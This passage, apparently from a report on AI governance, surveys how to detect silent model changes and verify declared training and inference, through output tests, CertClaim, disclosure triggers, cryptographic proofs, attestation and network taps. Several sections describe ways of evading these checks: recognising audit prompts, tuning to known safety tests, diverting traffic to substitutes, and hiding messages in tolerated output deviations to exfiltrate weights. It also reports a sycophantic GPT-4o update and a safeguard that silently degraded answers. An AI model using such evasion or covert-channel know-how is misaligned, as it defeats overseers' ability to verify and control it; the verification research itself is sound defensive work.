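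The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Within a week, the same product, under the same name, had therefore run on the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again.

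OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected only a subtle effect, and that its release notes gave too little information. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024.

Users noticed the flattery within days because it was so obvious. It took longer to explain a decline in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, all in the system layer:

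- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It restored the higher setting on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the tool kept forgetting why it had done things. Engineers needed over a week to find the cause, and they fixed it on 10 April.
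- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so a hash of the weights would not have revealed the changes. The update was only partly silent, because the company had explained the lower reasoning effort in a message inside the product. It could not have disclosed the bug, because it did not know about it. Each change reached different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline, which the company's own tests did not reproduce at first.

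Sometimes outsiders measure a change and cannot find out what caused it. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested whether models could decide which people or claims qualified under invented rules with nested exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 spacecraft-certification cases right, and it failed all ten reruns of each of the seven cases it had missed. In April, with the same prompt, test software and model name, it got 67 of the 68 right.

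Random variation is very unlikely to explain the improvement. Yet Anthropic documents its model names from the 4.6 generation onwards as referring to fixed snapshots. The company may have changed something around the weights, or the researchers may have changed something in their test without realising it. They had already withdrawn one finding that was probably caused by an error in their test software, and they sell a rival product whose main attraction is that it doesn't change. The improvement remains unexplained because there is no chain of custody that someone could use to settle the question.

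OpenAI has since shown that a company can document even a modest update. On 29 October 2026 it changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for free ChatGPT users, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI published an addendum to the system card the same day. The new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, and its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI gave the error rates only in a chart, without figures, but a clinic that had been recommending the free version to patients would still know to reassess it.

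Even when a developer publishes a general description of a system, users may not know how it handles their own requests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the system would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness without notifying the user, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or the safeguard had limited it. After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) in June that it would visibly redirect flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

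### Testing a service from outside

If the provider will not prove which model it runs, a customer can try to work it out from the model's answers, but asking the model to identify itself is no use. When an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on the platform OpenRouter in August 2026, users tried about 300 times to get it to identify itself and never got a credible answer (Xi, 2026, *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*).

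Xi got further by counting tokens. APIs report the number of tokens in each request, and families of models split text into tokens differently. If two services split text in the same way, their counts for a text $x$ can differ only by the length of any hidden instructions, so the difference should be the same for every text. For Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, it was:

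$$\text{tokens}_{\text{Ox}}(x) - \text{tokens}_{\text{GLM}}(x) = 75$$

Three unrelated models also had a constant or nearly constant difference on short prompts, but the difference varied on longer ones. Three days after these measurements, Zhipu revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Token counts identify a model family well but would miss most updates, because a retrained or compressed copy of a model normally splits text the same way as the original. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 also split text the same way, so Xi needed other evidence, such as the maximum length of a request, to identify the version.

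An *output-distribution test* can detect smaller differences. Models choose their words partly at random, so one unusual answer does not prove that the model is different. The tester therefore sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the claimed model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. To judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets thousands of times. The *p-value* is the proportion of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the measured one. If it is 5% or less, the tester concludes that the service is not running the claimed model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, MET, which uses 25 prompts asking for continuations of Wikipedia text and collects ten answers to each.

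Frequent testing of this kind gets expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a cheaper method, which uses prompts for which two different next tokens are almost equally likely. When the randomness setting is low, even a tiny change to the model can change which token it produces. The method detects changes about as well as tests that need extra information from the provider, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best test that uses only the model's answers. It can show that the model has changed, but not what changed or whether the change matters.

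*Fingerprints* are meant to identify the model. LLMmap sends eight specially written queries and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Another method, KBF, uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model tends to give the same wrong answer each time. Xi cites an audit of unofficial services that advertised well-known models, in which 45.83% of LLMmap checks failed.

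That figure probably includes some honest services. When Lu and colleagues tried LLMmap on services that were actually running the claimed model in its default setting, it failed 14.6% of them. The two studies tested different services, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other, but the gap is large enough that many of the unofficial services were probably not providing the model they advertised.

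### CertClaim

A service can give unusual answers even when its provider is running the model it promised. The provider might have switched off the model's reasoning mode, added a system prompt or used the developer's own lower-precision weights. This is a particular problem with coding agents, where the provider controls most of these settings. Lu and colleagues designed CertClaim, published in November 2026, to allow for such changes.

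When the open model Qwen3.5-27B was served honestly in nine legitimate settings, each of the six published methods tested would have led an auditor to accuse the provider in at least one setting. Three of the methods, including MET, rejected the honest provider in every audit when reasoning was off.

The team then used their own measurements to check whether better evidence would solve the problem. When they compared each honest service with the default setting alone, they wrongly rejected it in 68.6% of audits. When they compared it with all nine permitted settings, the figure fell to 1.4%. For the other seven models in the study, the false rejection rate ranged from 5.6% to 86.8% with one reference setting and from 0% to 7.1% with all permitted settings.

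A test that compares the service only with the default setting makes more false accusations as it collects more data. If the provider has switched reasoning off, the service does behave differently from the default, and a longer audit detects this with more certainty. Using only evidence from the coding sessions, the average rate of false accusations for the open models rose from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four. When the test used the full list of settings, the rate never went above 3.9%.

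Allowing some distance from the default does not work either. Three unauthorised alterations to the weights, including one that removed the training to refuse harmful requests, changed the agent's behaviour less than three of the permitted settings did. A tolerance wide enough to accept the honest services detected none of the three altered copies.

CertClaim instead treats the list of permitted settings as part of the provider's claim. The auditor runs the genuine model in each setting $g$ and calculates a p-value, $p_g$, for how well that setting accounts for the behaviour of the service. The auditor rejects the claim only if every setting fails:

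$$\max_g p_g \leq 0.05$$

An honest provider is using one of the settings on the list. The p-value for that setting will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and including the other settings can only raise the maximum p-value. The risk of a false accusation is therefore at most 5%, however long the list is, provided the auditor's reference data are sound.

The evidence comes mainly from coding tasks. Each batch contains three tasks, each in two versions. For example, the auditor may ask the agent to check its work in only one version of a task, or a tool may fail temporarily in only one version. The auditor records details such as how often the agent makes calls and when it switches between reading, editing and testing. Questions outside the coding sessions give more direct evidence about the weights.

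All this evidence has to match the model in the same setting. Otherwise, a cheap copy could pass because its coding resembled the model's in one setting and its answers to the separate questions resembled the model's in another. In tests on a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B served in a permitted setting, this rule caught the copy every time, compared with 66.7% of the time when each kind of evidence could match a different setting.

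Across eight claimed models, five of them closed, the team ran about 37,000 agent sessions. With the threshold set so that 1% of honest services would fail, CertClaim caught 97% of substitutes on average. The table gives a score for each kind of substitute, on which 1 means that every substitute looked more suspicious than every honest service and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| What the provider ran instead | CertClaim | Best earlier method |
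|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | 1.000 | 0.877 |
| Another model from the same developer | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| A further-trained or edited copy | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| A lower-precision copy | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| A blend with a related model | 0.877 | 0.728 |

Most of the failures came from blends of the coding model Devstral and its predecessor in which the claimed model made up at least three-quarters. This gap is worrying for anyone trying to detect silent updates, because light extra training might also change the weights only slightly.

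A provider that knew about the test could try to evade it. One batch of tasks still detected the substitution in at least 88% of audits when the provider sent half of its traffic to a substitute, and in at least 71% when it sent a quarter. Evasion worked better when the provider recognised the separate questions and answered half of them with the genuine model, which reduced detection of the 4-bit copy to 15%.

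The coding tasks can also reveal that a request comes from an auditor. Given ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier recognised at least 99.6% of the audits built from artificial tasks, but at most 1.1% of those built from real problem reports from software projects. Artificial test conditions similarly allowed Volkswagen's software to detect the laboratory test, and the solution in both cases is to test under ordinary conditions.

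CertClaim's biggest limitation for this purpose is that an auditor checking a closed model has to trust the developer's own service as the reference. For an open model, the auditor can download the weights instead. Using the developer's service works for catching a reseller who passes off a cheap model as an expensive one. But if the developer itself replaces the model, the reference changes too, and the answers still match. An auditor could compare later answers with ones saved on release day, but would then need to know which settings the developer was allowed to change in the meantime.

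The list of settings is in effect a small design declaration, and the 68.6% and 1.4% figures show how much an auditor gains from having one. Lu and colleagues built their lists from public information, with six to nine settings for each model. A provider writing its own list would have reason to make it long, because each extra setting is one more that a substitute could resemble. The team proves that adding settings can only lower the best detection rate any such test can achieve. An authority should therefore approve the list beforehand, much as the FDA approves a change plan, and not let a provider add settings after failing a test.

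### Testing every week

Even a well-designed test causes trouble if an authority repeats it often and treats each result separately. Suppose that it tests an honest provider every week, that the tests are independent, and that each has a 5% chance of a false accusation. The chance of at least one within a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93$$

The provider should expect two or three false accusations a year. Even at the 1.4% rate CertClaim measured for Qwen3.5-27B, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 52%. A single failed test is therefore a good reason to question the provider, but not to fine it.

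The authority could keep the risk for the whole year below 5% by setting a much stricter threshold each week, about 0.1% (5% divided by 52). But a substitute that differs only slightly from the real model might never produce strong enough evidence in one week to meet that threshold.

Lu and colleagues describe a way to accumulate evidence instead. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1. In one version of their formula, the auditor multiplies it each week by

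$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

where $p$ is that week's p-value, and accuses the provider only if the score reaches 20. An honest provider has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many years the tests go on. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the score by about 2.2, so it would take four such weeks in a row to get there from the start. A p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. The auditor needs new tasks and new reference data every time, which adds to the cost. The score also tends to sink while a provider is honest, so the method is slower to catch one that cheats after a long period of good behaviour.

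### When a change should trigger disclosure

Detecting a change does not settle whether the provider should have reported it. Abraham and Bucknall point out that rules on AI use terms such as "material change" without tying them to any measurable change in behaviour. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score moves by more than a set amount, refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
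| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set limit while the model's name stays the same | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, filter, retrieval component, router, tool, tokenizer or inference budget | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The paper gives examples of thresholds but does not settle what they should be, or which behaviours matter enough to measure.

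The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because a provider knows when it has edited a system prompt and does not have to measure the effect. It would have covered all three changes to Claude Code, including the one with the bug. The log entry for 26 March would have described what the engineers intended rather than what the software did, but it would have given anyone investigating the complaints a date to start from. The same trigger would apply when the benefits office gives its assistant a payment tool. The drawback is that developers change popular harnesses very often, so although logging each change takes little effort, somebody has to find the important ones among many entries.

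The sycophantic version of GPT-4o might not have set off the capability trigger, because OpenAI's tests did not measure sycophancy. It would have been more likely to set off the drift trigger, since flattery affects the answers to all sorts of ordinary prompts. But the experiments with Qwen3.5-27B suggest that the drift trigger would react strongly when a provider switches reasoning off and might miss a lower-precision copy of the weights. Missing such a copy is acceptable if the aim is to tell users about changes in behaviour, but an inspector who wants to know which weights are running needs another method.

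None of the triggers would apply when the fraud team starts using the benefits assistant, because they concern changes to the system and not to its use.

The main objection, which Abraham and Bucknall raise themselves, is that providers could tune their systems to the tests. If the safety tests consisted of 500 known prompts, a provider could keep its refusal rate on those prompts steady while loosening the filter for everything else, and truthfully report that no threshold had been crossed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but accept that this would only reduce the problem. Secret prompts also stop being secret once testers send them to the provider's servers.

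Customers can make tuning harder by testing on their own requests. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, proposes running the old and new models side by side on live traffic. Where they give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the update can only have done harm where they differ. If $\rho$ is the share of requests on which they disagree and $\Delta$ is the increase in the error rate, then

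$$|\Delta| \leq \rho$$

If the benefits office found that two snapshots classified 2% of claims differently, the new one could be at most 2 percentage points less accurate on that kind of claim. If that limit is too high, staff need to check only a sample of the disagreements. In Balachandran's experiments, updates that needed human checking required a median of 327 checked answers, compared with 2,906 when people checked requests at random. The guarantee also holds if the operator looks at the results continuously, which avoids the problem with weekly tests.

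The method suits tasks with a definite right answer, such as sorting claims, and its guarantees do not cover open-ended conversation. The language models in the experiments were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Above all, the customer needs access to both versions, so the supplier has to announce the update and keep the old snapshot running for a while.

Independent testers also face a legal obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as doing so. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for transparency, explicitly bans it. The other five prohibit using the service to build competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

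Abraham and Bucknall therefore want a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Any notice should come after the test, because a provider that knew who was testing and when could send those requests to the original model.

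## Checking declared computing work inside a data centre

An inspector with access to the machines in a data centre could check how a developer trained a model and which weights its servers are running. Tests from outside can show that a service has changed, but they cannot establish either of these things. The inspection methods are at very different stages of development, and each requires the inspector to trust something, whether a chip maker or a second set of computers.

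A developer might tell an authority that it will train a model with particular code and data on a named cluster of chips, then offer that model to customers. The inspector would have to check that the final weights came from the declared training and that customers' answers come from those weights.

### Committing to the records

Before training starts, the developer hashes the code, the dataset and the starting weights, and sends the hashes to the authority. This commits the developer to these versions without the authority seeing the files.

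Training adjusts the weights in a long series of small steps. The developer divides the run into, say, 30,000 segments. At the end of each one, it saves the weights as a *checkpoint* and sends its hash to the authority. Each segment starts from the previous segment's checkpoint, so the hashes form a chain from the starting weights to the finished model. The developer has to keep the checkpoints in case the inspector asks for them. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the checkpoints would take up 60 petabytes.

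Commitments stop a developer from changing its account of the training once it knows what the inspector wants to see. They do not show on their own that the account is true, because a developer can hash a false record as easily as a true one.

### Recomputing a segment

The inspector now picks a segment. The developer has to produce the checkpoint at its start and the data and code used in the segment, all matching the hashes on file. A separate computer reruns the segment. If the result has the same hash as the next checkpoint, the declared code and data produce that checkpoint from the earlier one.

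An honest rerun can give a slightly different result because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. AI chips split large sums among many circuits, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the machine is handling at once. If a different order changes even one digit of the result, the hash changes too.

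Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that this problem is mostly one of record-keeping, at least for inference, which means running a finished model. Repeated runs of ordinary software gave identical results, down to the last bit, when five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the format used;
- the way the model was divided among chips;
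- the software versions;
- the number of requests in each batch.

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and logging it takes one whole number per step. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software let parallel calculations add to a shared total in whatever order they finished.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia's chips on an ordinary processor. In a test on one component of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. By contrast, switching between two major versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1–5%. Rounding can therefore help the inspector, because it tends to reveal false statements about the hardware or software and often reveals unreported requests in the batch.

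Training is harder to repeat exactly because its software makes more use of sums whose order can vary. Versions with a fixed order exist, and Cankaya notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek prefers them for its large training runs. But *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that recomputing fine-tuning on different devices did not reproduce the results exactly. The errors were small but grew with the length of the recomputed segment, as rounding differences accumulated. An inspector who expects such errors has to accept any result within a tolerance, which leaves some room for cheating. Shorter segments would reduce the errors but require more checkpoints.

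People disagree about how much exact replay would burden developers. In the comments on Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft, a critic argued that exact replay would force companies to freeze their whole software stack or keep revalidating it, and that serious work would then move to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results. The critic conceded this for inference but not for training. Published measurements also go little further than inference.

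The inspector needs a fast computer to rerun the work and may not trust any that are available. Cankaya's system overview suggests rerunning it on a fast, untrusted machine, then using a much simpler trusted device to compare the output with the result the developer claimed. The fast machine receives the inputs but not the claimed result, so it cannot fake a match.

### What 300 checks can establish

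Rerunning everything would cost as much as the original training, so the inspector checks a sample. If a share $p$ of the segments is false and the inspector checks $n$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 1% of segments false and 300 checks, this is $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$. The total number of segments hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. Cankaya's system overview gives the chances for other samples:

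| Checks | Chance of catching at least one if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The 95% figure holds only if the developer commits to every segment before anyone knows which ones the inspector will pick, and cannot predict or influence the choice. The list must also be complete, because the inspector cannot pick a segment that is not on it. Every false segment in the sample must also fail its check. If half of them passed because of a generous tolerance, the figure would fall to $1 - 0.995^{300} \approx 0.78$.

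Honest segments also have to pass. If 1% of them failed because of faults or rounding, an honest developer would have the same 95% chance of at least one failure, and a failure would be very weak evidence of cheating. Cankaya's system overview proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on how to determine whether a failure came from an error or a lie, but it does not specify the procedure. The critic considered this the weakest part of the plan, because a cheat's failures could be mistaken for false alarms.

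For training, the most doubtful assumption is that as many as 1% of the segments are false. A company that secretly runs forbidden requests on a large scale has to falsify many records, but a developer that wants to alter a model may need to falsify very few, since a little extra training can change the model's behaviour a lot. If only one of 30,000 segments is false, 300 random checks have a 1% chance of finding it. The inspector could also check segments in which the weights changed unusually much.

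Sampling a training run also takes a fairly large amount of computation. Checking 300 of 30,000 segments takes 1% of the original computation. For a run of $10^{26}$ operations, that is $10^{24}$, a tenth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. Sampling inference takes much less because each request is small. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 requests would give a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports 0.1% of its requests. Rerunning that many requests of average length would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that OpenRouter, a platform for many companies' models, handles in a day.

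### Proofs that replace the rerun

A cryptographic proof lets the inspector check a computation without rerunning it. The developer's software writes the computation as a very large set of equations and proves that it has values that satisfy all of them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how this works for a neural network. Most of the work consists of very long sums. The inspector checks a sum by sending a series of random challenges, each of which halves what remains of it, and a false total will almost certainly fail. For steps that are awkward to write as arithmetic, the developer proves that every pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim being proved.

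The inspector has to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the developer's chips. The disadvantage is the computation needed to make the proof, though for inference this has fallen quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that can prove that a committed model with 32 billion parameters produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. It also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, an earlier system that Xia and colleagues include in their survey. Each ran on a single GPU, though not the same kind.

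| System | Model size (parameters) | Tokens in each sequence | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 0.39 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 0.023 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,024, in batches of 24 | 0.009 seconds |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proving every request would be too slow and expensive, but proving a sample is affordable. Even with zkLLM's slower proofs, Cankaya's system overview estimates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

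Sable works only with whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model and serve the converted version. On a standard text, the converted model's first choice for the next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Converted versions of two newer models scored within two points of the originals on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. The converted model is still a different system from the original, so the safety tests should use the converted version.

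Some researchers save time by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random sample of a model's layers, and tried this once on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) opens only the values along a path through the network. Its method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a whole computation by a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM to make a proof. However, its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and they include some of the model's weights.

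Proofs of training are far less practical. Xia and colleagues report that one system took two to four minutes to prove a single step of fine-tuning, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a final proof that a laptop could check in under 0.2 seconds. Both systems train only a small add-on and leave the main model fixed, so full training would probably take longer to prove. Even if proving took only 1,000 times as long as training, proving a three-month run on the machines that carried it out would take 250 years, and proving a 1% sample would take two and a half years.

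*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving how well the finished model performs. The auditor chooses the test questions only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer cannot train the model on them. The developer then proves what score those weights get, which could be a score for refusing harmful requests. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, and this time does not depend on how long training lasted. Such a proof would let an outsider tie a test result to particular weights, which none of the nine developers in the Silent Updates Scorecard allows. It would not show what data went into the model.

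### Attestation when the model goes into service

The invented developer now loads the finished weights onto its servers. An inspector could recompute a sample of the requests, but it takes much less work to check a signed record of what the hardware is running. Many recent chips can produce one using a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area designed to keep out even the server's operating system. When software starts there, the chip computes a hash of the code and its initial state, then signs the hash with a secret key linked to the manufacturer's certificates. The inspector uses those certificates to check the signed hash, called an *attestation*, and compares the hash with the declared one. Several authorities can check the same attestation without trusting one another.

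*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) is a test environment for regulators built this way, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. It covers part of the system layer as well as the weights. For each user request, KNOX lists the tool calls and system operations that the task needs. A monitor blocks anything else and adds every decision to a signed record. If the benefits office's assistant tried to make a payment while drafting a letter, the monitor should stop it and the record should show the attempt. The attestations added less than 1% to the running time.

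This all requires trusting Intel and Nvidia, and Duddu and colleagues do not consider attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. A developer has that access to its own servers. A national regulator might accept the risk, particularly if its inspectors visit, but rival governments probably would not. According to Cankaya's system overview, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

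Attestation also does not show how the developer made the weights. If the developer altered them before loading them, the chip would correctly report the hash of the altered file. The inspector needs the chain of checkpoints to know whether that is the right hash.

### Recording a cluster's traffic

A network tap copies or records what passes along a cable, so it can produce evidence about a cluster without relying on the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for governments that do not trust each other's electronics. The device sits on every link between the cluster and the outside world, hashes the contents of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector later picks some of the hashes, and the developer must supply the original traffic and show, by recomputation, that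 the declared models produced it.

A developer could hide information from the tap in the technical labels on each packet of data, or in the packets' timing. The device therefore overwrites the labels and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some labels have to be random for security, and a side that chose the random numbers alone could use them to send messages. So each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them.

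The developer and the inspector check each other with optical splitters, in which fused glass fibres divide the light into two copies. One splitter gives the developer a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that no secrets are leaving with them. Another splitter lets the inspector's equipment check that the developer has not altered the hashes on the way. A splitter contains no processor, so both sides can inspect it fairly easily.

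No one has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They point out that other researchers have built equipment that cleans up traffic at this speed, and that stock exchanges already use fast taps. These are good reasons to think the parts would work, but the combination still needs testing by people trying to defeat it.

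Most of the paper's other figures are estimates. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs served customers at full speed for a year, the developer would need 1,260 petabytes to store the text it sent out. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The inspector would store 200 petabytes of hashes. Both storage figures are deliberately pessimistic, because they assume that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead.

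The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. If recomputation is slightly inexact, the inspector has to tolerate small deviations, and a developer could use them to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that would add up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation would close most of this gap.

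Taps at the edge are also better suited to inference than to training. They would record the dataset entering the hypothetical developer's cluster and the finished model leaving it, but not the steps between. Inspectors would need taps on the much faster connections among the chips to observe those steps. Either way, guards and sensors are needed to make sure that the cluster has no other connection to the outside.

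### Checking without seeing the weights

A developer is unlikely to agree to these checks if inspectors could use them to steal its model. Hashes protect most of the information, unless the inspector can guess what was hashed. A model's vocabulary may have around 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single packet containing one token and otherwise predictable data, the inspector could hash every possibility and find the match. Hashing 100 packets together removes this problem, according to Cankaya and colleagues.

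Recomputation needs the real weights and data, so it has to take place somewhere that both sides accept. Cankaya's system overview puts it in a sealed room inside the developer's data centre, with at least three small groups of computers, including one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All the groups receive the same inputs, and a result leaves the room only if they agree on it. Normally, the inspector learns only that the checked records were in order. Equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads has worked on a similar principle, analysing the radiation from a warhead and showing the inspector only a pass or a fail.

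Even this can leak a little information, because a dishonest device could send a one-bit message by disagreeing with the others on purpose. The two sides would therefore have to set a limit on unexplained faults.

Zero-knowledge proofs would be neater because no inspector's machine would handle the weights. FlashProve already hides them, but Solberg warns that Sable would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so for now Sable suits open models.

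### Machines that nobody declared

A developer whose declared training run is genuine could pass every check and still have trained a more dangerous model in a building it never declared. None of these methods would reveal the second model. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with plants that a state has not declared.

Hidden work on declared machines is easier to find. Inspectors can add up the work they have verified and compare it with what the chips could have done in the time. They can also fill a machine's spare memory with random data and ask for pieces of it at short notice, which leaves little space for anything else. Cankaya's system overview treats the memory check as optional, and experiments with it are at an early stage.

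Electricity use roughly indicates whether a site is running large numbers of chips. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a rate of false alarms. Software using more detailed data from the cluster has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work.

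Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Billing records and coarse power monitoring are usable today. Cryptographic proofs of training and on-chip meters that count operations still need basic development, although they are among the mechanisms an agreement between countries would need most.

### Six layers of verification

No single method covers everything, so Baker and colleagues propose building several systems that work largely independently. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

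| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of their own work for confidential analysis | Inspectors must trust the chips' suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar sensors show how much work the chips did, and trusted computers rerun a sample | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted clusters |
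| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to verify |

The scheme is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, not for small companies or university laboratories. Its main attraction is that several layers can catch the same violation. If, for illustration, three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, it would escape all three only one time in eight.

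The last three layers need no new technology, and they can also help to find undeclared data centres. For example, an engineer who has worked in one knows that it exists. Baker and colleagues think the three technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. The open problems include detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun, and checking that a finished chip matches its published design.

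### How much an audit can promise

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classifies audits of AI companies by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), the auditor relies mostly on what the company says. At the highest, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying hard to deceive them.

| Level | Typical duration and rough cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
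|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; rules that staff ignore in the areas examined | Undeclared training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chip supply |
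| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An AAL-2 auditor would reproduce some of the company's own tests and use statistical signatures to confirm that customers get the audited model.

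The two highest levels are not yet feasible. AAL-3 would use continuous monitoring and cryptographic records of training, and AAL-4 would add hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and several audit teams working separately. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. These dates look optimistic for anything that depends on new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be a further four years before enough data centres had it.

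## Proposals for international declarations of AI systems

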